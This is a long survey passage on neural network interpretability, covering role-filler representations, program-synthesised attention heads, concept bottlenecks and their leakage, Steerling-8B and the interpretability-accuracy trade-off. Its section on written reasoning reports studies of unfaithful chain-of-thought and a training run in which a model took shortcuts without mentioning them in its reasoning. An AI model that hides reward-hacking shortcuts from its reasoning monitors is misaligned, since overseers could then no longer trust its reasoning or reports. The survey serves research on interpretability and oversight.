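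3. Give the decoder the equation's vector in place of the encoder's, and count a success only if every letter of the output is correct.

Nothing guarantees that this will work. If a letter's role is its position from the left, for instance, the equation requires that

vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z)

because Q in first place and S in second place both cancel out. A neural network can represent the lists in countless ways that break this rule.

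McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the reversing network. In every copy, the equation with the two-way roles from step 1 worked for at least 99.98% of the test lists. They then tried four kinds of network on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations and above 99% in the others.

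Two comparisons make it unlikely that the equation succeeds just because it is flexible. A scheme that defines a letter's role by its neighbours gives the equation 729 roles to fit, against 21 for the two-way scheme, but it did worse. A scheme that gives every letter the same role, so that the vector records which letters are in the list but not their order, failed on all three tasks. The same scheme worked well when the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically instead, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, so the networks seem to develop the structure that their task requires.

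### From letters to language models

McCoy and colleagues studied the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence in seven language models, none with more than 27 billion parameters. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave the decoder vectors from their equation instead. The decoder reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", perfectly from either kind of vector.

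For longer sentences, the decoder reconstructed 71% exactly from the vectors in the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Given the equation's approximations of those vectors, it reconstructed 96% exactly, even though it had been trained on the originals. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow a role–filler pattern imperfectly and that the equation removes the imperfections. They connect this to Smolensky's 1988 view that networks come close to symbol systems without exactly being them. They describe this as an in-between position, and here it applies to an ordinary network.

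Because the researchers trained the decoder themselves, this experiment shows what information the vectors contain but not whether the language model uses that information. To test this more directly, they gave GPT-OSS problems in arithmetic, logic, Python code and three kinds of grammatical change, such as turning a statement into a question. At all 25 layers, they replaced the model's vectors for every word or symbol that varied between problems. Its accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

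This result needed much more detailed roles, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x". McCoy and colleagues wrote a program for each task to assign them. GPT-OSS has to identify the subject of a sentence itself, but the researchers' program supplies that information to the equation. So the equation describes how the model stores a sentence, but not how it analyses one. The researchers compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow.

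### Moving a word by arithmetic

If the parts of the equation correspond to parts of the model's representation, changing one part should change the answer in a predictable way. To move "clever" from the subject to the object, McCoy and colleagues subtract one role–filler pair and add another:

new vector = old vector − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

In practice, they have to make this kind of change in many places, because the vectors for later words also contain information about "clever". They tested such edits on a task in which GPT-OSS puts a sentence into the present tense. After they moved an adjective from the object to the subject, the model gave the right answer for the altered sentence 98.0% of the time. They could also change −2 + 3 × −4 into −2 + 8 × −4, and the model's answer usually changed from −14 to the correct −34. Across 31 kinds of edit,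 the average success rate was 90.3%.

Editing only a word's own vectors still replaced it with another word fairly reliably, but moved it to a new position much less often. Information about a word's identity is mostly in that word's own vectors, while information about structure is spread across the sentence.

These edits change every number in a vector, and the claim that single neurons have clear functions concerns a different part of a transformer. Each word has a vector that passes from layer to layer, and within each layer a large set of neurons takes this vector as input and adds something to it. Cammarata and his colleagues study those neurons, while McCoy and colleagues fit their equation to the vector. The neurons could therefore have clear functions even if the individual numbers in the vector have no clear meaning.

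### Combinations the equation had not seen

An equation might also fit well by memorising a separate vector for every pair, such as C in third place. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they fitted the equation. If the network stored each pair separately, the equation could at best guess which withheld letter goes in which withheld position. With three withheld pairs, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, so a guess would be right one time in six.

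The equation did substantially better than this for almost every network. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one transformer that interleaved letters. So in nearly all cases, the network represents C in third place by combining a representation of C with a representation of third place.

This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a network would need to be systematic. However, the networks had been trained on all these combinations, and many earlier studies found that networks perform poorly on new ones. In one, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build systematic vectors only for combinations it was trained on. The image network in the Raven's system was similarly weak on new combinations of attributes.

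The equation may also work less well outside tasks like these, where exact rules determine every answer. Much of everyday language depends on degrees of similarity and on what usually goes together. McCoy and colleagues think the model's departures from a perfect role–filler pattern may help make it good at language. They have not tested whether the pattern holds as closely when a model writes a story or interprets a joke.

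### Replacing attention heads with Python

A program is easier to read than an equation with hundreds of fitted numbers. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to replace attention heads in four language models with short Python programs. Each head uses a table of weights, with one row per word, to determine how much that word draws on the others.

They recorded these tables while the models read simple stories, gave a summary to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to write a program that would produce the same table from the text alone. The score for a program is the overlap between its table and the real one. At each position, one takes the smaller of the two weights and the larger of the two, and then divides the total of the smaller by the total of the larger. For example, if a row of the real table is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and the program produces 0.5,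 0.5, 0, the overlap is

(0.5 + 0.2 + 0) / (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.7 / 1.3 = 54%

Generating the 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150. Hayes and colleagues then compared every head with all the programs written for its model and kept the best match. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, so the larger models were easier to fit. The program Claude wrote for a head was rarely the best match for it. In TinyLlama, the best match for 99.9% of the heads was a program written for another head, so many heads evidently follow common patterns.

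In the next test, programs replaced some heads' attention tables in the language models, starting with the closest matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models increased their perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5–10% of the heads. On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30–40% of their heads replaced.

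Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting the same heads instead of replacing them with programs. On the questions, deletion did little more harm than replacement until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Many of the closest matches are heads that attend mainly to the first word of the text and contribute little. The replacement result therefore doesn't show that a third of the attention in a language model is already a readable program. The programs do better than deletion once replacement reaches heads that contribute more, which is better evidence that they capture something useful.

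The programs also describe only which positions a head attends to. The network's learned weights still determine what information the head collects there and what later layers do with it. The result is a partly readable hybrid that gradually loses accuracy as programs replace more heads. Other researchers have obtained complete programs, but from simpler or specially designed networks. Hayes and colleagues mention transformers trained in a modified form that allows conversion into discrete programs, and recurrent networks for algorithmic tasks that researchers have turned into finite state machines, which move between a fixed list of states.

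### Is there still a separate middle category?

If the middle category means neural networks whose vectors contain roles and fillers, it now seems to include many ordinary language models, at least when they do rule-governed tasks. The category remains separate from ordinary deep learning only if it matters whether people designed the structure.

Readers know less in advance about an ordinary network than about Plate's system, where a person who has the role vectors can query a sentence directly. To read GPT-OSS in a comparable way on six narrow tasks, McCoy and colleagues had to guess suitable roles, write programs to assign them and use more than 3,000 hours of processing time. Their equation might also describe more structure than the network has, since roles that mark position from both ends can perfectly imitate a network that counts only from the left. A successful fit does not identify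 the type of code, because the equation can reproduce all the major vector symbolic architectures.

Designing a structure can also guarantee that an operation works. In the Raven's system, for example, unbinding a single object is mathematically exact. The structure in GPT-OSS is approximate, and researchers have confirmed it only for the kinds of input they have tested. This difference matters to anyone who needs an edit to work every time rather than 90% of the time.

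This advantage is smaller when the designed network learns its own roles. Researchers knew from the TP-Transformer's design where to look for roles, whereas McCoy and colleagues had to establish this by experiment, but the design did not specify what the roles meant.

The role–filler codes found in ordinary networks may also explain why the TP-Transformer was only about as accurate as an ordinary transformer of similar size. If training already produces such a code, building one in would add little accuracy. The gain could be larger when data are scarce. Language models learn from vastly more words than a child hears, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that a system might need some built-in bias towards symbols to learn as much as a child does from so little data.

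## Does a layer of named concepts make a network readable, and what does it cost?

McCoy and colleagues had to work out which roles a trained network was using. With a concept bottleneck, people choose a list of named concepts before training, such as "bone spurs" or "striped wing". The network scores its input on each concept and computes its answer from those scores alone. A person can read the scores and, if the list is short, follow how they lead to the answer.

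### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an old design that had lost ground because ordinary networks were more accurate. They took a standard image network, resized one layer so that it had one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron to match labels that people had supplied. The first part of the network, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the second part, f, turns the scores into an answer:

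answer = f(g(x))

Training tries to minimise this total:

error in the answer + λ × (error in concept 1 + error in concept 2 + …)

The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no agreed meaning. If λ is very large, the answer has almost no influence on the concept scores.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

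- Joint training adjusts both parts at once, using the total above.
- Sequential training finishes the first part, then trains the second part on the first part's scores.
- Independent training gives the second part the true concept labels to learn from, although it receives predicted scores once the network is in use.

### Birds and knee X-rays

One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The X-ray column shows the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

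| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learned the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On birds, every bottleneck was less accurate than the ordinary network. The joint version was 2.4 percentage points less accurate, even though the bottlenecks had extra information from concept labels. Its error rate was 3.7 points higher than that of the network in the last row, which learned from the same labels but did not have to base its answer on them.

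On X-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did slightly better than both ordinary networks. The sequential bottleneck also matched the ordinary network's accuracy when trained on about a quarter of the X-rays. The task suited them because radiologists use these ten concepts to decide the grade. So how much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends heavily on whether people already have a list of concepts that nearly determines the answer.

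The bottlenecks also relied less on misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct the bone spur score, and the second part of the network will recalculate the grade. An ordinary network has no labelled score for her to correct.

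Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, because its second part was trained on true labels.

Replacing the joint model's scores with the true values could also increase its error, as it did slightly on the X-rays when the researchers reduced λ from 1 to 0.01. The second part of the model had evidently learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

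### How a score can hold more than its name

Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a network that tells gulls from penguins has a single concept, "has wings". It gives gulls a score of about 0.9 and penguins about 0.6, because a penguin's wings look less typical. A person would read both scores as "has wings". But the final layer might calculate

10 × (has wings) − 7.5

and answer "gull" if the result is positive and "penguin" if it is negative. The gull gets 1.5 and the penguin −1.5, so both answers are right. Yet both birds have wings, so having wings cannot be what distinguishes them. If somebody corrects the penguin's score to 1, the result becomes 2.5 and the network calls the penguin a gull.

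Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in the X-ray task by training bottlenecks with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, but the joint bottlenecks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. The most accurate bottleneck used a concept whose true value gave an error of 0.80. A single number named after one clinical feature therefore carried nearly enough information to match an ordinary network.

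Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to see which parts of a photograph affected each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that such maps may be unsuitable for this purpose. Another likely reason for these results is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so a network could predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from any part of the bird's body.

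### Leakage without joint training

Joint training pushes the network to put information about the answer into the concept scores. Sequential training removes that pressure, because the first part is trained without reference to the final task. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this information can still leak into the scores.

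One experiment used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always no, which couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that learned to do this from the concept scores should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A concept score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between yes and no. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even very low scores contain information about which digit is in the image.

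In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the joint bottleneck had neurons for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random yes case scores higher than a random no case, with ties counting as half. If both known concepts are true, the answer must be yes, and if both are false, it must be no. If only one is true, the missing concept decides. Half of the yes cases and half of the no cases are of this undecided kind, so a quarter of all pairs are ties. The best AUC from the true values of two concepts is therefore

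1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875

The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have contained information about the third concept, even though it had no neuron of its own.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

Leakage often makes a network more accurate, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies people as male or female, in which the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. Researchers can detect leakage by training one simple classifier on true concept values and another on predicted scores, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the classifier trained on predicted scores is more accurate, those scores contain information beyond the true concept values.

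*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a network's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. This measure can miss a lot of leakage. When Margeloiu and colleagues used all ten X-ray concepts, predicting from the true values gave an error of 0.16, while the joint bottleneck had an error of 0.42. The bottleneck made so many mistakes on the X-rays that its accuracy stayed well below that limit, so this kind of measure would show no leakage even if every score contained extra information.

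The commenter on Drexler's essay worried that complicated computation would move into a system's unlabelled parts. In a leaky bottleneck, it moves into the labelled parts instead, where people are less likely to look for it.

### What the repairs cost

Independent training prevents the second part from learning to use small differences between scores, because that part receives only true labels during training. Margeloiu and colleagues thought independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. Its error rate on birds was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Some of joint training's advantage may therefore have come from leakage.

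A designer can also round every score to yes or no before the final layer. In the penguin example, both birds would get a 1 and the trick would stop working. But rounding also removes legitimate information about how certain the network is, and combinations of yes/no answers can still form a code. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, so 112 attributes are more than enough to encode 200 species. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

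In the three-concept task, an unnamed neuron added to capture whatever the list left out didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes contained information about the other two. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated didn't work either, because uncorrelated numbers can still determine one another. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, even though it determines the square exactly.

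Other designs give each concept several numbers instead of one. Their purpose was to recover accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may be less interpretable than the original, because they have more room for extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does, using one training run per design:

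| Design | Extra information about the answer |
|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 |
| Several numbers per concept | 0.098 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Even if its concept scores are accurate, they do not explain its answer. A low leakage score is therefore not enough to show that a person can understand a decision by reading the concepts.

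*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares a newer design with a label-free bottleneck, which gets its concept labels from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase. One test shuffles the concept information. A network that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance (10% on a dataset with ten categories). The label-free bottleneck leaked strongly, while the new design showed no sign of leakage. However, the test switched off a safeguard in the label-free bottleneck that would otherwise have removed all its concepts.

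Some researchers now defend leakage. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the missing information has to reach the answer somehow, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that making the final layer use only the bottleneck can substantially reduce performance. Mahinpei and colleagues also saw leakage as a useful warning. If detailed scores predict the answer much better than yes/no values do, the list probably needs different or finer concepts. Leakage may therefore help accuracy or developers, but people who have to rely on the concept names for an explanation are still worse off.

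### Language models with a concept layer

Classifying a text may need only a short list of concepts. An early method had GPT-4 label each text and trained a simple predictor on the labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) instead gives named concepts their own neurons inside the language model. This method can handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts without GPT-4 labels.

A model that writes about any subject needs a far longer list. The AI company Guide Labs built one with about 33,000 named concepts for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words and can fill in several at once. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how its concept layer divides the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

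h = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own vector, which the model multiplies by a score between 0 and 1. Steerling learned its about 100,000 discovered concepts without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some that people later recognised, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages.

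The model's last step is linear, so the score for a possible next word is the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose h is (3, 2) and the word "goal" has the vector (1, 1). The score for "goal" is their dot product, 5. If the named concepts supply (1.8, 0) of h, the discovered ones (0.7, 1.5) and the remainder (0.5, 0.5), they contribute 1.8, 2.2 and 1 to the score. A person can see exactly how much the named concepts added, and can reduce the score for "goal" by turning one of them down.

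The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts always add up to the original vector. Because no information is lost, this layer is not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense. Madsen and colleagues randomly removed the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to each word, and removing the remainder has only a small effect on several tests. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which have no names until somebody studies them, like the features a sparse autoencoder finds in an ordinary network.

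### How much of Steerling can people read?

Guide Labs needed labels for over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), far too many for people to write, so it used a separate system called Atlas. To check the names Atlas produced, the researchers showed human raters groups of characteristic words and asked them to rate how well different names fitted, from 1 to 5. Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and similar but wrong names 2.72. This is good evidence that the names describe the groups of words, but Steerling's scores could still contain other information.

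The labels also apply to whole passages, typically of 150 tokens or more. To compare its scores with a label, the model estimates the chance that a concept appears at least once. If it gives two words scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6

Training can therefore correct the model about whether a passage concerns a subject, but the labels never show which word expresses it.

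Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains possible. In their example, a score named "sports" also contains hidden information about gender. The exact effect of changing the score could still be calculated, but the name would describe only part of what the score contains. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept layer contains about 4% of the model's weights, and a transformer turns the prompt into concept scores, so Steerling is readable mainly in its last step.

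### Steerling against ordinary models

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical paper, compares Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven tests. The figures are the company's own, except for two of OLMo 2's scores, which come from external evaluations. GSM8K tests school-level mathematics, and the last column averages the other six tests.

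| Model | Training compute | All seven tests | GSM8K | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling is within about 10% of the other models' average and ahead of those with comparable training budgets. The second claim is true of LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of Steerling's GSM8K score. On the other six tests, it is slightly behind both. Steerling's late training included additional mathematics and code, which may explain much of that score. LLaDA, the other diffusion model in the table, used about twice Steerling's computing power and scored ten points higher.

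These models also differ in their data and training, so the table can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training models with and without the layer at many sizes. The models with it were slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap stayed about the same as computing power increased. On this evidence, a concept layer with a remainder reduces performance only slightly, but it also restricts the model much less than the bottlenecks for birds and X-rays do.

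### Written reasoning is also a readable layer

People can also read the steps that a reasoning model writes out, which don't require a list of concepts. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls these steps a boon for safety researchers. But the answer does not have to depend on the steps alone, because the model can still use the question and its internal vectors.

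*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tests models for misleading reasoning by asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, probably because of a bias towards yes that the arguments didn't mention. These contradictions occurred at rates of up to 13% in commercial models, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek's R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The test catches only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so the low rates don't rule out other omissions.

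A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy if the model cannot easily control it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports that leading models had little of this control. This may not hold for every developer's models. In October, Cheng (2026) reported in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini models generally had more control than OpenAI's.

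Training can also make the written steps less informative. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

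If the signs in the solutions count shortcuts accurately, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was not part of any production model.

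A poster in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* had raised a similar objection to Guide Labs' method. The poster argued that if developers train the layer that people inspect, the model may look interpretable while its named concepts have no effect on its decisions. Steerling's design partly addresses this objection, because each concept score directly changes the scores of possible next words. Its training also rewards the model for matching labels of what a text contains, whereas Google's accidental penalty rewarded a model for leaving something out. But a concept score can match its label and still contain other information, so the training does not guarantee that the name fully describes the score.

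## Has the trade-off between interpretability and performance been measured?

Concept bottlenecks lost accuracy on bird photographs but not on knee X-rays, so whether a readable layer reduced accuracy depended on the task. DARPA's chart implied a general trade-off but included no data. Researchers have since looked for one using several methods, including comparing models on hundreds of datasets and asking users which models they find clear.

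### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. She argues that because data are limited and noisy, many different models usually fit them about equally well. She thinks the set of models with error rates negligibly different from the best model's is often large, and that a large set of accurate models will often include one that people can read.

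Test scores also vary by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time will score between about 77.5% and 82.5% on 95% of random 1,000-case tests. A readable model that scores one point lower than a complex one may therefore be no worse.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 items of information, and its formula is secret. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, learned a few short rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

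This does not prove that every dataset has a readable model that performs as well as the best one. If the answer depends on a complicated pattern, every accurate model has to capture it. Rudin's claim is strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. A single pixel has no such meaning, so even a short rule about pixels would be hard to understand.

### Tables of data

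Several studies support Rudin on tabular data (tables with a row for each case and a column for each property). *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early test in which Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The loss can still be noticeable. If guessing gives 40% errors and a complex model gives 10%, a simple model with 90% of that improvement gives 13%, which is 30% more errors than the complex model.

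More recent studies have concentrated on generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives their form as

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

If x₁ is age, the curve f₁ shows how much each age raises or lowers the prediction. A person can view a term with two inputs as a coloured map.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively so that none lost merely because of poor settings. They found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability. They measured performance but judged interpretability themselves, by inspecting the models' curves.

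A readable model may exist but take a long time to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which is an additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best when the task was to predict a number. Methods that explicitly look for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax".

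Additive models fail when the answer depends on combinations of inputs. They cannot represent exclusive-or, for much the same reason that single-layer perceptrons cannot. Exclusive-or requires f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) to exceed a threshold t only when exactly one input is on. The sums for the two cases with one input on must therefore total more than 2t, and the sums for the other two cases at most 2t. But both totals equal f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1), so no choice of f₁ and f₂ works. Adding a two-input term solves this case, but a pattern that involves ten inputs at once would need a term that nobody could draw. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly finds that additive models perform worse where such high-order interactions dominate, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

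According to the same paper, gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, generally outperform deep networks on tables. DARPA's chart therefore has the wrong method at the top for one of the most common kinds of data.

Additive models may also be less clear than they look. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that different sets of curves can describe the same model. Suppose two columns, a and b, are identical. The formulas 3a, 3b and 5a − 2b then make the same predictions, but b has no effect in the first, a positive effect in the second and a negative effect in the third. An awkward consequence of Rudin's argument is that if many readable models fit equally well, they can give readers different explanations of the same data.

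Some neural networks for tabular data can also be read as rules. *NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) redesigns the artificial neuron so that it compares each input with a threshold before summing the results. In one example, six attributes take whole numbers from 1 to 4, and the answer is yes if exactly two of them equal 1. The first layer checks whether each attribute is below 1.1 and counts how many are. In the next layer, one neuron turns on if the count is above 1.9 and another turns on if it is below 2.1. The network answers yes only if both are on, so a reader can recover the rule from the thresholds.

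Siciliano and colleagues report that their networks did better than traditional interpretable models and at least about as well as standard neural networks. This suggests that a structured network can be readable without losing accuracy. But the usual training method cannot handle hard thresholds, so the trainable versions use softer ones, which make the rules approximate. The final layer can also be laborious to read, since if it combines ten yes/no values with different weights, there are 1,024 cases to check.

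### What users find explainable

In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) first combined earlier charts into one assumed order, from most accurate and least explainable to the reverse: deep neural networks, ensembles of models, support vector machines, decision trees and linear regression. They then measured the accuracy of all five on a simpler and a more complex dataset, and asked end users, who act on a model's predictions but do not build it, to rate how explainable each model was.

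Herm and colleagues found that the trade-off was much less gradual than the assumed order implies, with ratings falling a little at each step towards a more accurate model. The trade-off also depended on the situation, including the complexity of the data. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had reached the same conclusion with four datasets covering high-stakes and low-stakes uses. They warned against applying recommendations based on the theoretical order across different applications.

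In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues attached explanations to a complex model that performed well. Such explanations might show which inputs mattered, or what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. They could raise users' ratings, but the effect depended heavily on the type of explanation. One weakness of ratings is that they can rise without the model becoming any easier to analyze, since an attached explanation doesn't alter the model's calculations. Ratings may help predict whether people will act on a model's advice, but they don't measure whether people could predict its next answer.

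### One tree in two versions

Most comparisons change both the learning method and the model's structure. *Taxonomic Networks* compares two versions of a model with the same structure, a tree that sorts images into categories from broad to specific. In the symbolic version, each category stores the average and variance of every pixel. In the neural version, each branch stores weights that send an image left or right.

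For one pixel, if the two categories below a branch are equally common, the translation from symbolic to neural is:

weight = (left average − right average) / variance

bias = (right average² − left average²) / (2 × variance)

If the pixel's average brightness is 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right, with a variance of 0.1, the weight is 6 and the bias is −3. The branch then calculates 6 × brightness − 3 and sends the image left if the result is positive, that is, when the brightness is above 0.5.

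The reverse translation has no single answer. Averages of 0.7 and 0.3 with a variance of 0.067 also give a weight of 6 and a bias of −3. The neural version does not record what a typical member of each category looks like, so the translator has to go back to the images to choose an answer.

| Dataset | Symbolic accuracy | Neural accuracy | Symbolic run time | Neural run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
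| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.42% | 96.29% | 86 seconds | 133 seconds |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 84.04% | 86.72% | 89 seconds | 131 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 33.73% | 37.95% | 234 seconds | 169 seconds |

The symbolic version ran on one processor core and the neural version on a graphics processor. On all three datasets, the symbolic version was more accurate when only a few images were available. With all the images, the two were almost equally accurate on digits, and the neural version was more accurate on clothing and photographs.

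Both versions use the same kind of tree, so giving up structure alone doesn't explain the neural version's lead. The tree itself may still lower accuracy, since ordinary image networks get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 right, while neither tree reaches 40%. The trees may be readable, since categories such as shirts, trousers and shoes appear at the middle levels of the clothing tree, but nobody tested how well people could use them.

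### Most weights at zero

The most direct measurement of a trade-off comes from the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues built at OpenAI. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. A weight at zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. They start with all the weights and reduce the share they keep over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

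To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some Python code. For each task, they look for the smallest part of the network that can still do it. An algorithm leaves the weights alone and decides which neurons and channels (single numbers passed between layers) to switch off, trying to minimise

task error + k × (number of neurons and channels kept)

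where k sets how strongly it favours small circuits. A neuron that is off stays fixed at its average activity, so it can't respond to the input. The target error is 0.15, which means that the model typically gives the right continuation a probability of e^−0.15, or about 86%.

The surviving network is the circuit for that task, and its size is its number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues average the 20 sizes using the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very large circuit. When they instead switch off only the circuit, the model's performance on the task drops severely, so the model does depend on those parts.

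### How to read one point

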